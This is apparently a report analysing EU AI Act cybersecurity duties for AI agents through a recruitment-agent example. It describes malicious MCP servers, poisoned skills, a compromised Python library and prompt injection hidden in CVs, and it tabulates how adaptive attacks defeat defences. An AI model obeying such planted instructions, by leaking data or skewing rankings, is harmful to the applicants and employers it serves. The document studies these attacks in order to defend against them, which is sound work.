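A tool server is a program, often written by an outside developer, that gives agents tools for tasks such as sending email. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools to agents. The server also supplies the tool descriptions that the model reads. Its maintainer can therefore hide instructions in a description or change the server's code, which the model usually doesn't read.

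The first malicious MCP server found in real use, postmark-mcp, imitated an official tool from Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi found that its first 15 versions worked properly. The next version, 1.0.16, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version number and the theft.

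If the recruitment agent had used this tool, the developer would have received a copy of every interview invitation and rejection. The model would not have detected this, because the tool reported each email as sent. A scaffold rule restricting who can receive email would not have prevented it, because the tool added the extra address after the scaffold approved the call. The mail server's logs would have shown the extra address. A provider that examined version 1.0.15 before putting its agent on sale would have found nothing wrong.

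Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but this is little more than a guess because it assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package Used to Steal User Emails*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from the public registry. The developer deleted it after Koi contacted him, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it installed.

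### A marketplace of malicious skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that an agent loads to learn a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes skills as content that the agent is "expected to trust, follow, and reuse". This makes them attractive to attackers, because the agent's training to ignore instructions from strangers does not apply to instructions in a skill. A skill also runs with whatever access the agent has. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill, once installed, can gain complete control over the agent's identity.

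ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026 Koi audited 2,857 of its skills and found 341 malicious ones, a figure it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a wider count of at least 1,184 from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make theirs look popular. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, linked 314 malicious skills to one user.

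Most of these attacks were not very novel. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% offered a harmless-looking task but required fake software to be installed first. It describes most of the skills as conventional malware adapted to agents, although a few tried to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in only 157, or about 0.16%. The higher figure probably reflects one poorly guarded marketplace during a large campaign, while the lower one excludes skills that the researchers could not confirm were malicious. The number of people who installed the malicious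 ClawHub skills does not appear to be known.

Skills are easier to check than web pages that the agent comes across while working. *SkillGate* (2026) notes that people install and keep skills, so they can screen them before installation. The recruitment agent's provider could block skills from public marketplaces, since the job hardly requires them. Otherwise, a recruiter looking for a better way to format interview notes could install one without telling anybody.

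### A compromised software library

The scaffold and the tool servers are ordinary programs, and most use open-source packages that rely on other packages. One such package is LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its software. The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside server.

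PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked the files. Willison (2026) cites a lower count of 46,996, which covers only 46 minutes. Neither figure is the number of people affected, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Some of those affected may never have heard of LiteLLM. The LiteLLM team warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed it automatically. Willison also cites a finding that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Users of the project's official ready-made image were safe because it specified exact versions.

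PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and checksum of every package a program uses. It also suggests waiting a few days before installing a new release, except for urgent security fixes, so that others have time to report problems. A three-day wait would have prevented the LiteLLM infection but would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, nine days before OSV published its entry.

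### How far the Act's two terms reach

The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". This includes both the web pages a model is first trained on and the examples used for fine-tuning. It does not include the recruitment agent's retrieval store or memory, because the model's parameters don't change when it reads a document or a note. The store and memory would count as training data only if the provider later trained the model on them.

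Under the Act, an attack counts as model poisoning only if it targets a component that is both pre-trained and "used in training". A downloaded model that the provider fine-tunes meets both conditions. If the provider runs the same model unchanged, it is still pre-trained, but the provider does not use it in training. A court might well read the words broadly enough to cover this case, since it would be odd to exclude a backdoor merely because the provider had done less work. It could hardly stretch them to cover a tool server, which nobody has trained and which the agent connects to only at runtime. The same applies to skills and software packages.

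Security agencies use broader categories than Article 15(5), which lists poisoning but not the rest of the supply chain. Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI Agents*, a report from Finland's transport and communications agency, treats supply chain vulnerabilities as a separate threat from data and model poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies in Britain, the United States, Japan and New Zealand, counts software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the AI supply chain. OWASP's *Development-time threats* supports the Act's approach to one part of the problem, since it places backdoors and biased fine-tuning in agents under the existing kinds of data and model poisoning.

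### What the draft standard adds

The draft's definition of model poisoning covers the manipulation of "model parameters, model architectures, training processes, or pre-trained components". It omits the words "used in training", which appear in the draft's scope, so it includes a backdoor in a model that the provider runs unchanged. The definition is missing from the free sample but appears on the catalogue page of iTeh, a company that sells standards.

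CEN-CENELEC extends the term "data poisoning" to inference and retrieval data. The wording is awkward, since most of those data aren't used for training, but it plainly covers the recruitment agent's retrieval store. It probably also covers stored memories, tool descriptions and the written instructions in skills, because each becomes inference data once the scaffold adds it to the context window.

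It does not work for program code that the model never reads. The extra line in postmark-mcp did not poison any data the model used, and it was not model evasion either, because the model made no mistake. On the wider reading of "confidentiality attacks", the term covers the theft of the emails. The table shows how far the two poisoning terms cover each part of the recruitment agent.

| Component | Outsiders who could tamper with it | Poisoning under the Act? | Poisoning under the draft? |
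|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Anyone who publishes on the web | Yes | Yes |
| Downloaded model | Its publisher or host | Yes, if the provider trains it further | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples | Outside suppliers of data | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval store | Applicants and other authors of documents | No | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the agent summarises | No | Probably |
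| Tool server | Its developer | No | Probably for descriptions, not for code |
| Skill | Its publisher | No | Probably for instructions, not for code |
| Software package | Its maintainers, or someone with their login | No | No |

Where the answer is "no", the general duty in Article 15(5) may still apply. The developer of postmark-mcp altered the output of every agent that used it by adding an extra recipient to each email. Users had chosen to install his tool but had not authorised him to copy their mail. The vulnerability would be that the system accepted a new version without checking it. This fits CEN-CENELEC's term "operational vulnerability", which means an exploitable weakness in an AI system's environment, configuration or use.

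The LiteLLM attack is a harder case because the malicious code stole credentials, which does not by itself alter an agent's use, outputs or performance. On a literal reading, the general duty would apply only once somebody used a stolen key to interfere with the agent. CEN-CENELEC also leave the security of software components mostly to conventional standards. This division makes sense, since a lock file protects an agent just as it protects payroll software, and the Cyber Resilience Act has its own rules on components. But a provider that followed only the AI standard could miss the attack.

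CEN and CENELEC could settle most of the doubtful cases by naming memories, tool descriptions, skills and tool servers in the standard's binding list of AI-specific assets. They could also extend the clause on model poisoning to outside components that an agent loads after release, and require a new check whenever a component changes. The tests for resistance to poisoning could include a false memory note and a tool that becomes malicious after an update. For ordinary packages, it would probably be enough to refer to the conventional security standard that the provider must also follow.

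## Whether defences can make an agent resilient

No known defence stops every attack on an agent that reads documents from untrusted sources. Article 15 still requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, so a provider has to show that any attacks that succeed are rare or harmless enough to accept. Some defences try to make the model harder to fool. Others assume that someone will eventually fool it, so they limit the harm that can follow.

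### Defences inside and around the model

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions by showing it documents that contain commands and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. A provider that rents its model from a developer depends on that developer for this training.

Input marking needs no training. In spotlighting, the scaffold marks or encodes outsiders' text to set it apart from trusted text. In prompt sandwiching, the scaffold repeats the recruiter's request after the CV, so the model reads the real task last.

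Detectors are separate, usually small models that classify text as safe or suspicious before the agent acts on it. Some check the agent's tool calls instead. A detector called MELON runs the agent a second time on the same document, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls, an instruction in the document probably caused them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences generally depend on what a model has learned, so they give no hard guarantee. They can still make attacks rarer, though how much rarer is disputed.

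### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The automated attacks repeatedly tried a text, scored the result and revised the text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

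| Type of defence | Name | Attack success rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and input marking | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting and input marking | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
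| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The percentages are shares of attacked test cases, and the attacker could refine the text many times in each case. They are not comparable between defences because the tests differed. RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so they are less relevant to Article 15(5).

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching did about as well on those attacks, with rates as low as 1%. On a subset of scenarios, automated search for attacks succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

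A job applicant would be a much weaker attacker than Nasr and colleagues, who assumed plenty of computing power and whose automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. An applicant sees only an invitation or a rejection, perhaps three weeks later. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how often applicants would succeed against the recruitment agent, but the results do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A provider's test report should therefore state who attacked the agent, what they knew about its defences and how long they kept trying.

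Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Detectors help less with CVs, because applicants mostly hide keywords, and the detectors Zhang and colleagues tested rarely caught hidden keywords.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Models and their safeguards have improved since then. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. Those in the table come from Anthropic itself, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an earlier VentureBeat article, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

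| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser | Each attack counted, up to 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
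| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser | Each attempt counted | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | All attempts | 0% in Anthropic's own software |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

The browser tests probably got harder, which would explain why Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.5. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% in the same comparison as Opus 4.8.

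An agent's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment but usually failed within 200 when it controlled a screen. A provider therefore cannot copy a figure from the model's documentation into its own documentation. It has to test the recruitment agent on CVs, applicants' websites and email.

The quality of the safeguards matters as well. Anthropic's original browser safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it down to 1.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two layers of safeguards. Probes inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls. The company called Fable 5.1 its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark.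 In the company's prompt injection tests, an older model could answer when a safeguard blocked a request, so the results reflect the whole product and not Fable 5.1 alone. A provider that rents only the model should find out which of these safeguards come with it.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 document for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gives a robustness score where higher is better. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

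Peters-Gill and colleagues published an independent comparison in October 2026, using a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Without extra defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attacked cases on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. They warn that the last result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for that model.

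### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the others went. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the provider would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Even if each applicant gets only one attempt at an employer, the product faces every applicant at every customer. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about seven in every 10,000 applications have a CV containing something like a command. If each of those seven had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one did would be about 7%. If each had a 31.5% chance, the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent without safeguards, the chance that at least one worked would be 93%.

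Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) For a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100.

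The likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the cases and succeed 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each case the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of cases, all in the second half. An average can therefore make an agent look more vulnerable to repeated attack than it is, and can also hide the few situations in which it is nearly defenceless.

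The formula also ignores what attackers and providers learn from earlier attempts. Attackers improve after a failure, and once one of them publishes a text that works, nearly all of the next thousand attempts may succeed. A provider that notices failed attempts can block the sender or fix the weakness. The Act's words "detect" and "respond to" therefore matter, because detecting and responding to early attempts can make later ones less likely to succeed.

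### Limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. It works even if the model follows every hidden instruction, because an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them. But it does not stop harmful sequences of permitted calls. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each action against everything the agent did before it. A scaffold could then, for example, block outgoing email once the agent has opened a confidential file. The paper is conceptual and does not test a working system.

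Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a rejection, but it works badly in bulk. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents can produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that the damage may happen before the request appears. A recruiter can check five invitations properly, but if she gets 75 rejections with an "approve all" button, she will probably press it.

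Meta's "Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, helps decide when approval is necessary. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes to records. It therefore applies to an agent that cannot send anything out but can mark a rival candidate as withdrawn. The recruitment agent has all three properties. Its provider could split the work so that one session reads CVs and another, with a fresh context window, sends email. This helps only if the first session passes on something too limited to carry an instruction,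 such as a score.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this idea into a general principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
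- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number, and another component combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: one model has tools but never reads outside text, while a second reads it but has no tools.
- Code then execute: the model writes a program that calls the tools and passes outside text to models without tools.
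- Context minimisation: the system deletes text, such as the user's prompt, once it has served its purpose.

All six design patterns restrict what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably secure with current language models, and recommend building agents for one application. A dedicated recruitment agent is therefore much more likely to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements than a general office assistant that is high-risk only because its provider did not exclude its use in hiring.

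### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains CaMeL's parts. For example, a recruiter might ask CaMeL to send the hiring manager a summary of every applicant with at least five years' experience.

1. A planning model sees the recruiter's request and the tool descriptions, but no CVs. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the CVs, extracts each applicant's experience, keeps those with five years or more, summarises their CVs and emails the result.
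2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores what they return in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a CV, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as "seven years".
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
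5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might forbid sending applicants' data to anyone outside the hiring team.

The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Text in a CV may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step that the planning model did not write. For example, if the program contains no call that deletes records, hidden text in a CV cannot make it delete any.

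The paper that introduced CaMeL reports that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the benchmark's attacks. This is stronger evidence than a detector's low attack success rate on the same benchmark, because CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

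CaMeL does not guarantee that the values are true. A hidden sentence can make the quarantined model return "twenty years" for an applicant who has two, and the program, running exactly as written, will then include that applicant. Policies can stop the summary from going to the wrong person, but they can't prevent errors in its content. Somebody also has to write the policies. CaMeL trusts the recruiter's own request, so a command that she pastes in from an applicant's email would reach the planning model.

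### CaMeL's successors

Securing each agent separately is not enough when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' data to a coworker on Slack. An instruction planted in the database made the system also email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent had pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request.

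Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. However, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. Many failures occurred because the program could not add a step when a result was unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

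CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a simplified model of every path it could take, then tests those paths against rules about the whole run. CaMeL's own policies look at one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules such as "send no rejection until a recruiter has confirmed it". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the violation to the planning model and requests a repair. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the way they simplify loops may block some safe programs.

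Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL in AgentDojo, and agents following them kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, which the agent clicked, landing on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking what the agent sees, but they expect any such defence for screen-using agents to be probabilistic. A provider should therefore avoid giving a recruitment agent a screen if the agent can use ordinary programming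 interfaces.

### The recruitment agent redesigned

One of the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a CV-screening assistant. Their most flexible secure design for ranking applicants uses map-reduce. A separate copy of the model reads each CV and either fills in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience and highest degree, or scores the CV against set criteria. Another component then ranks the applicants without seeing the CVs.

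The provider could build the rest of the agent around this. A planning model that never reads CVs would write the program for each request. Invitations would follow a template that takes the address from the application record and the time from the calendar. A recruiter would approve every message before it was sent. The agent could still read applicants' websites, but only through a copy of the model that holds no other applicant's data. Its long-term notes would come only from recruiters, which would also make changes in its behaviour easier to trace.

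A hidden instruction could then no longer make the agent email a stranger, open a rival's file or talk down the other candidates, as it did in Wirth's test. It could still raise the score of the applicant who wrote it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because an applicant could get the same result by sending a particularly good-looking CV. This comparison slightly understates the problem, since a recruiter can question invented experience that she can see, but not text hidden in white letters. The provider should remove text that a person could not see, and show the recruiter the passage each score is based on.

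The employer would lose quite a lot:

- The agent could not weigh two people against each other in free prose. It could fill in a template, such as "X has three more years of experience than Y", but a career changer whose strengths do not fit the form would probably score badly.
- It could not improvise. If a CV refers to a certificate in an attachment and the program has no step for attachments, the certificate goes unread.
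- It could not write its own replies. An applicant who asks about wheelchair access at the interview would have to wait for a person.
- The recruiter would have to approve messages that the original agent sent by itself.

Despite these drawbacks, the product still serves its purpose of turning eighty applications into a shortlist. The fixed form also helps, because every applicant faces the same criteria and an auditor can check how the agent applied them.

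### Two readings of "appropriate"

On one reading, resilience is appropriate if the provider has used the best defences generally available. Article 8 supports this reading by referring to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The reading also seems fair, since a company can hardly do better than the whole field. But if every known defence were weak, agents using the best of them would still comply, and applicants would be least protected when attacks were easiest.

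On the other reading, an agent that is too exposed to secure should not be sold for high-risk uses, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The weakness of this reading is that Article 9 sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. A strict authority could therefore use it against almost any agent, even though human recruiters are also easy to mislead.

The second reading fits the Act better. The measures the law expects from a provider depend on the state of the art, but the product may be sold only if the remaining risk is acceptable. These two tests conflict less than they seem to, because the state of the art now includes limits outside the model. For example, a provider falls short of the state of the art if it lets one model read eighty CVs, gives that model an unrestricted email account and adds a detector.

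Which defences count as "generally acknowledged" is debatable. Least privilege and approval for irreversible actions surely do. CaMeL and its successors are still mainly research systems, so a court might hesitate to require them. The simpler design patterns fall in between, and the case for counting them gets stronger as more products adopt them.

The original recruitment agent, which acts without approval and has all three of Meta's properties, should therefore not be sold for hiring. The redesigned version probably could be, if its provider can show that doctored CVs rarely change who gets an interview. A general office assistant that must read any content, access everything and act without approval would find it much harder to comply, and its provider would do better to genuinely exclude high-risk uses.

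### Evidence that would settle it

A provider needs different kinds of proof for actions and rankings. It can show from the scaffold's code that no text in a CV can make the agent take an action such as emailing a stranger. An assessor can check that argument without statistics, although testers should still look for mistakes in the code.

Rankings need a measured threshold. A useful one would limit the share of doctored CVs that reach the interview list only because of the doctoring. Test attackers should include people who know the agent's design, and the number of attempts should reflect how many applications the product receives across all its customers.

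The number of attempts also limits what can be concluded from a perfect score. If n independent attempts all fail, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zero successes in 129 attempts are compatible with a rate of 2.3%. To support the rate of one in 2,000 calculated earlier, a provider would need about 6,000 attempts with no successes.

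The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends partly on how well people would do the same task. An experiment could give the same doctored CVs to the agent and to recruiters and compare how often each shortlists the wrong person. The provider would have a good argument that the remaining risk is acceptable if the agent did no worse than the recruiters. If it did much worse, claiming to have used the best available defences should not be enough to justify the risk.

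The finished standard, or Commission guidelines on Article 15, could prescribe such a test even if they let providers set the pass mark. They would also need to specify how long a result stays valid. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition every quarter because security benchmarks go out of date quickly, and a provider could reasonably repeat its tests just as often.

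## Who must secure the agent, and under which law

A security duty is most effective when it falls on whoever can prevent the attack. For the recruitment agent, that could be the model's developer, the agent's provider, the employer or the author of a free software package. The provider can limit the agent's tools and test it on doctored CVs, but it cannot retrain a model it rents and may never learn which database account an employer has connected. The AI Act puts most of the duty on the provider. If customers install the agent on their own computers, the Cyber Resilience Act also applies, and its duties fall mainly on the company that sells the product.

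### What the model's developer owes

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide documentation to the companies that build on it. This must give them a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, how it interacts with other software and how much text it can take in. The annex does not include results of adversarial testing. Developers of the most advanced models must describe their adversarial testing, but in the documentation they keep for the authorities.

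The recruitment agent's provider may rent a model without learning how often attacks using hidden instructions succeed against it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the developer's duty to inform the provider about the model is underspecified. A developer could report that its model performs well on many tasks and add a few general caveats, and the provider would have few ways under the Act to demand more.

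Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which according to Nannini and colleagues are those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and any others the Commission designates. Developers of open-source models outside this class do not owe downstream companies even the Article 53 documentation. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions theft, leaks and attempts to get around safety measures, and suggests securing the model's weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Securing the weights protects against tampering as well as theft, since an intruder who can change them can plant a backdoor in every agent that uses them.

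The code of practice for these models emphasizes the risk of someone copying the weights. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. They also warn that attackers might hijack agents that AI companies use internally, and that these agents could then use their trusted access to steal models.

The European Parliament and Council state in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the code does bring a presumption of conformity.

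None of this obliges the developer to make the recruitment agent safe. Under the code, developers test their models with tools attached, and they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tricking an agent into shortlisting an applicant hardly fits any of these, so a developer can comply with Article 55 even if its model still follows instructions in a CV.

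### What the provider owes and what its suppliers must agree to

The provider has the full Article 15(5) duty for the finished agent, so it cannot excuse a successful attack by blaming the model. This duty continues after the sale. Under Article 20, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform deployers. A provider that hosts the agent could switch off its email tool for every customer the same day. If customers run the agent on their own servers, the provider may only be able to send out an update and ask them to install it.

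Article 25(4) requires the provider and each supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The duty covers suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list in 2026, which removed any doubt that the developer of a rented model must sign too.

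For the recruitment agent, a useful agreement would cover at least:

- notice before the developer replaces the model, and time on the old version to test the new one;
- attack success rates, with the number of attempts allowed;
- which of the developer's safeguards come with the rented model;
- a deadline for passing on news of attacks seen elsewhere.

The Act leaves these details to the parties, and a small provider will probably have to accept a large developer's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, but the sentence that allows this lists tools, services, components and processes, and the amendment did not add AI models. The AI Office could reasonably treat a model as a component. If it doesn't, providers would get no template terms for contracts with the model developer, the supplier they depend on most.

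Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not have to sign an agreement with the provider, unless they publish a general-purpose model. The volunteers behind a small library can hardly negotiate with every company that downloads it. The provider therefore has to check such packages itself, because they can be malicious, like the tool server, or compromised, like the LiteLLM library.

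### What the employer owes

The employer's main duties are in Article 26:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions, and take suitable technical and organisational measures to ensure this;
- have competent people with enough authority oversee it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and if using it as instructed may create a risk, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority;
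- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The employer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The Article does not require the employer to make the agent resistant to attack.

The provider can still use the duty to follow instructions to turn its security assumptions into legal duties for its customers. If its instructions require a database account that can read only applications for the current vacancy, an employer that connects an administrator's account breaches Article 26. The provider therefore has good reason to write "read-only access to current applications" rather than "configure access appropriately". It cannot leave every risk to its customers, however, because Article 9 requires it to reduce risks through design before it relies on instructions.

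### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), an employer takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk agent that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the only case in which the Article mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently. An employer that calls the agent its own "careers assistant" can agree with the vendor that the vendor keeps the duties, but it cannot count on a similar contract if it substantially modifies the agent.

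A change of purpose usually starts when an employer begins using a general office assistant to rank CVs. If the assistant's vendor never consistently excluded hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat the assistant as already high-risk, and the vendor would have the provider's duties. If the vendor did consistently exclude it, the employer becomes the provider.

That employer also gets the least help. Article 25(2), as amended, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But a vendor doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exemption is fair to the vendor, which never sold a hiring product. But the employer would have to secure an agent whose scaffold it may be unable to inspect, so it would do better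 to stop using the agent for hiring.

### New tools, memories and model versions

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is placed on the market or put into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. For Article 15(5), a sensible test is whether the change gives an attacker a new way into the system or access to something new. The table applies this test to the recruitment agent.

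| Change | Substantial modification? | Who has the provider's duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employer switches to another calendar with the same rights | Probably not | The original provider |
| The employer connects the payroll database, which the provider never considered | Probably | The employer |
| The employer connects a tool that the provider assessed in advance | No | The original provider |
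| The provider moves to a new model version under a plan it assessed before sale | No | The original provider |
| The provider switches to another company's model without such a plan | Probably | The original provider, which needs a new assessment |
| The agent's memory fills up within documented limits | Probably not | The original provider |
| The agent's rankings drift and nobody can trace why | Unclear | Probably the original provider |

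In the payroll case, once the employer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". By adding one tool, the employer could become responsible for the whole agent, including weaknesses in a scaffold it did not build. The original provider must still cooperate, but it has an incentive to assess as few tools as possible, because more additions would then shift responsibility to the customer.

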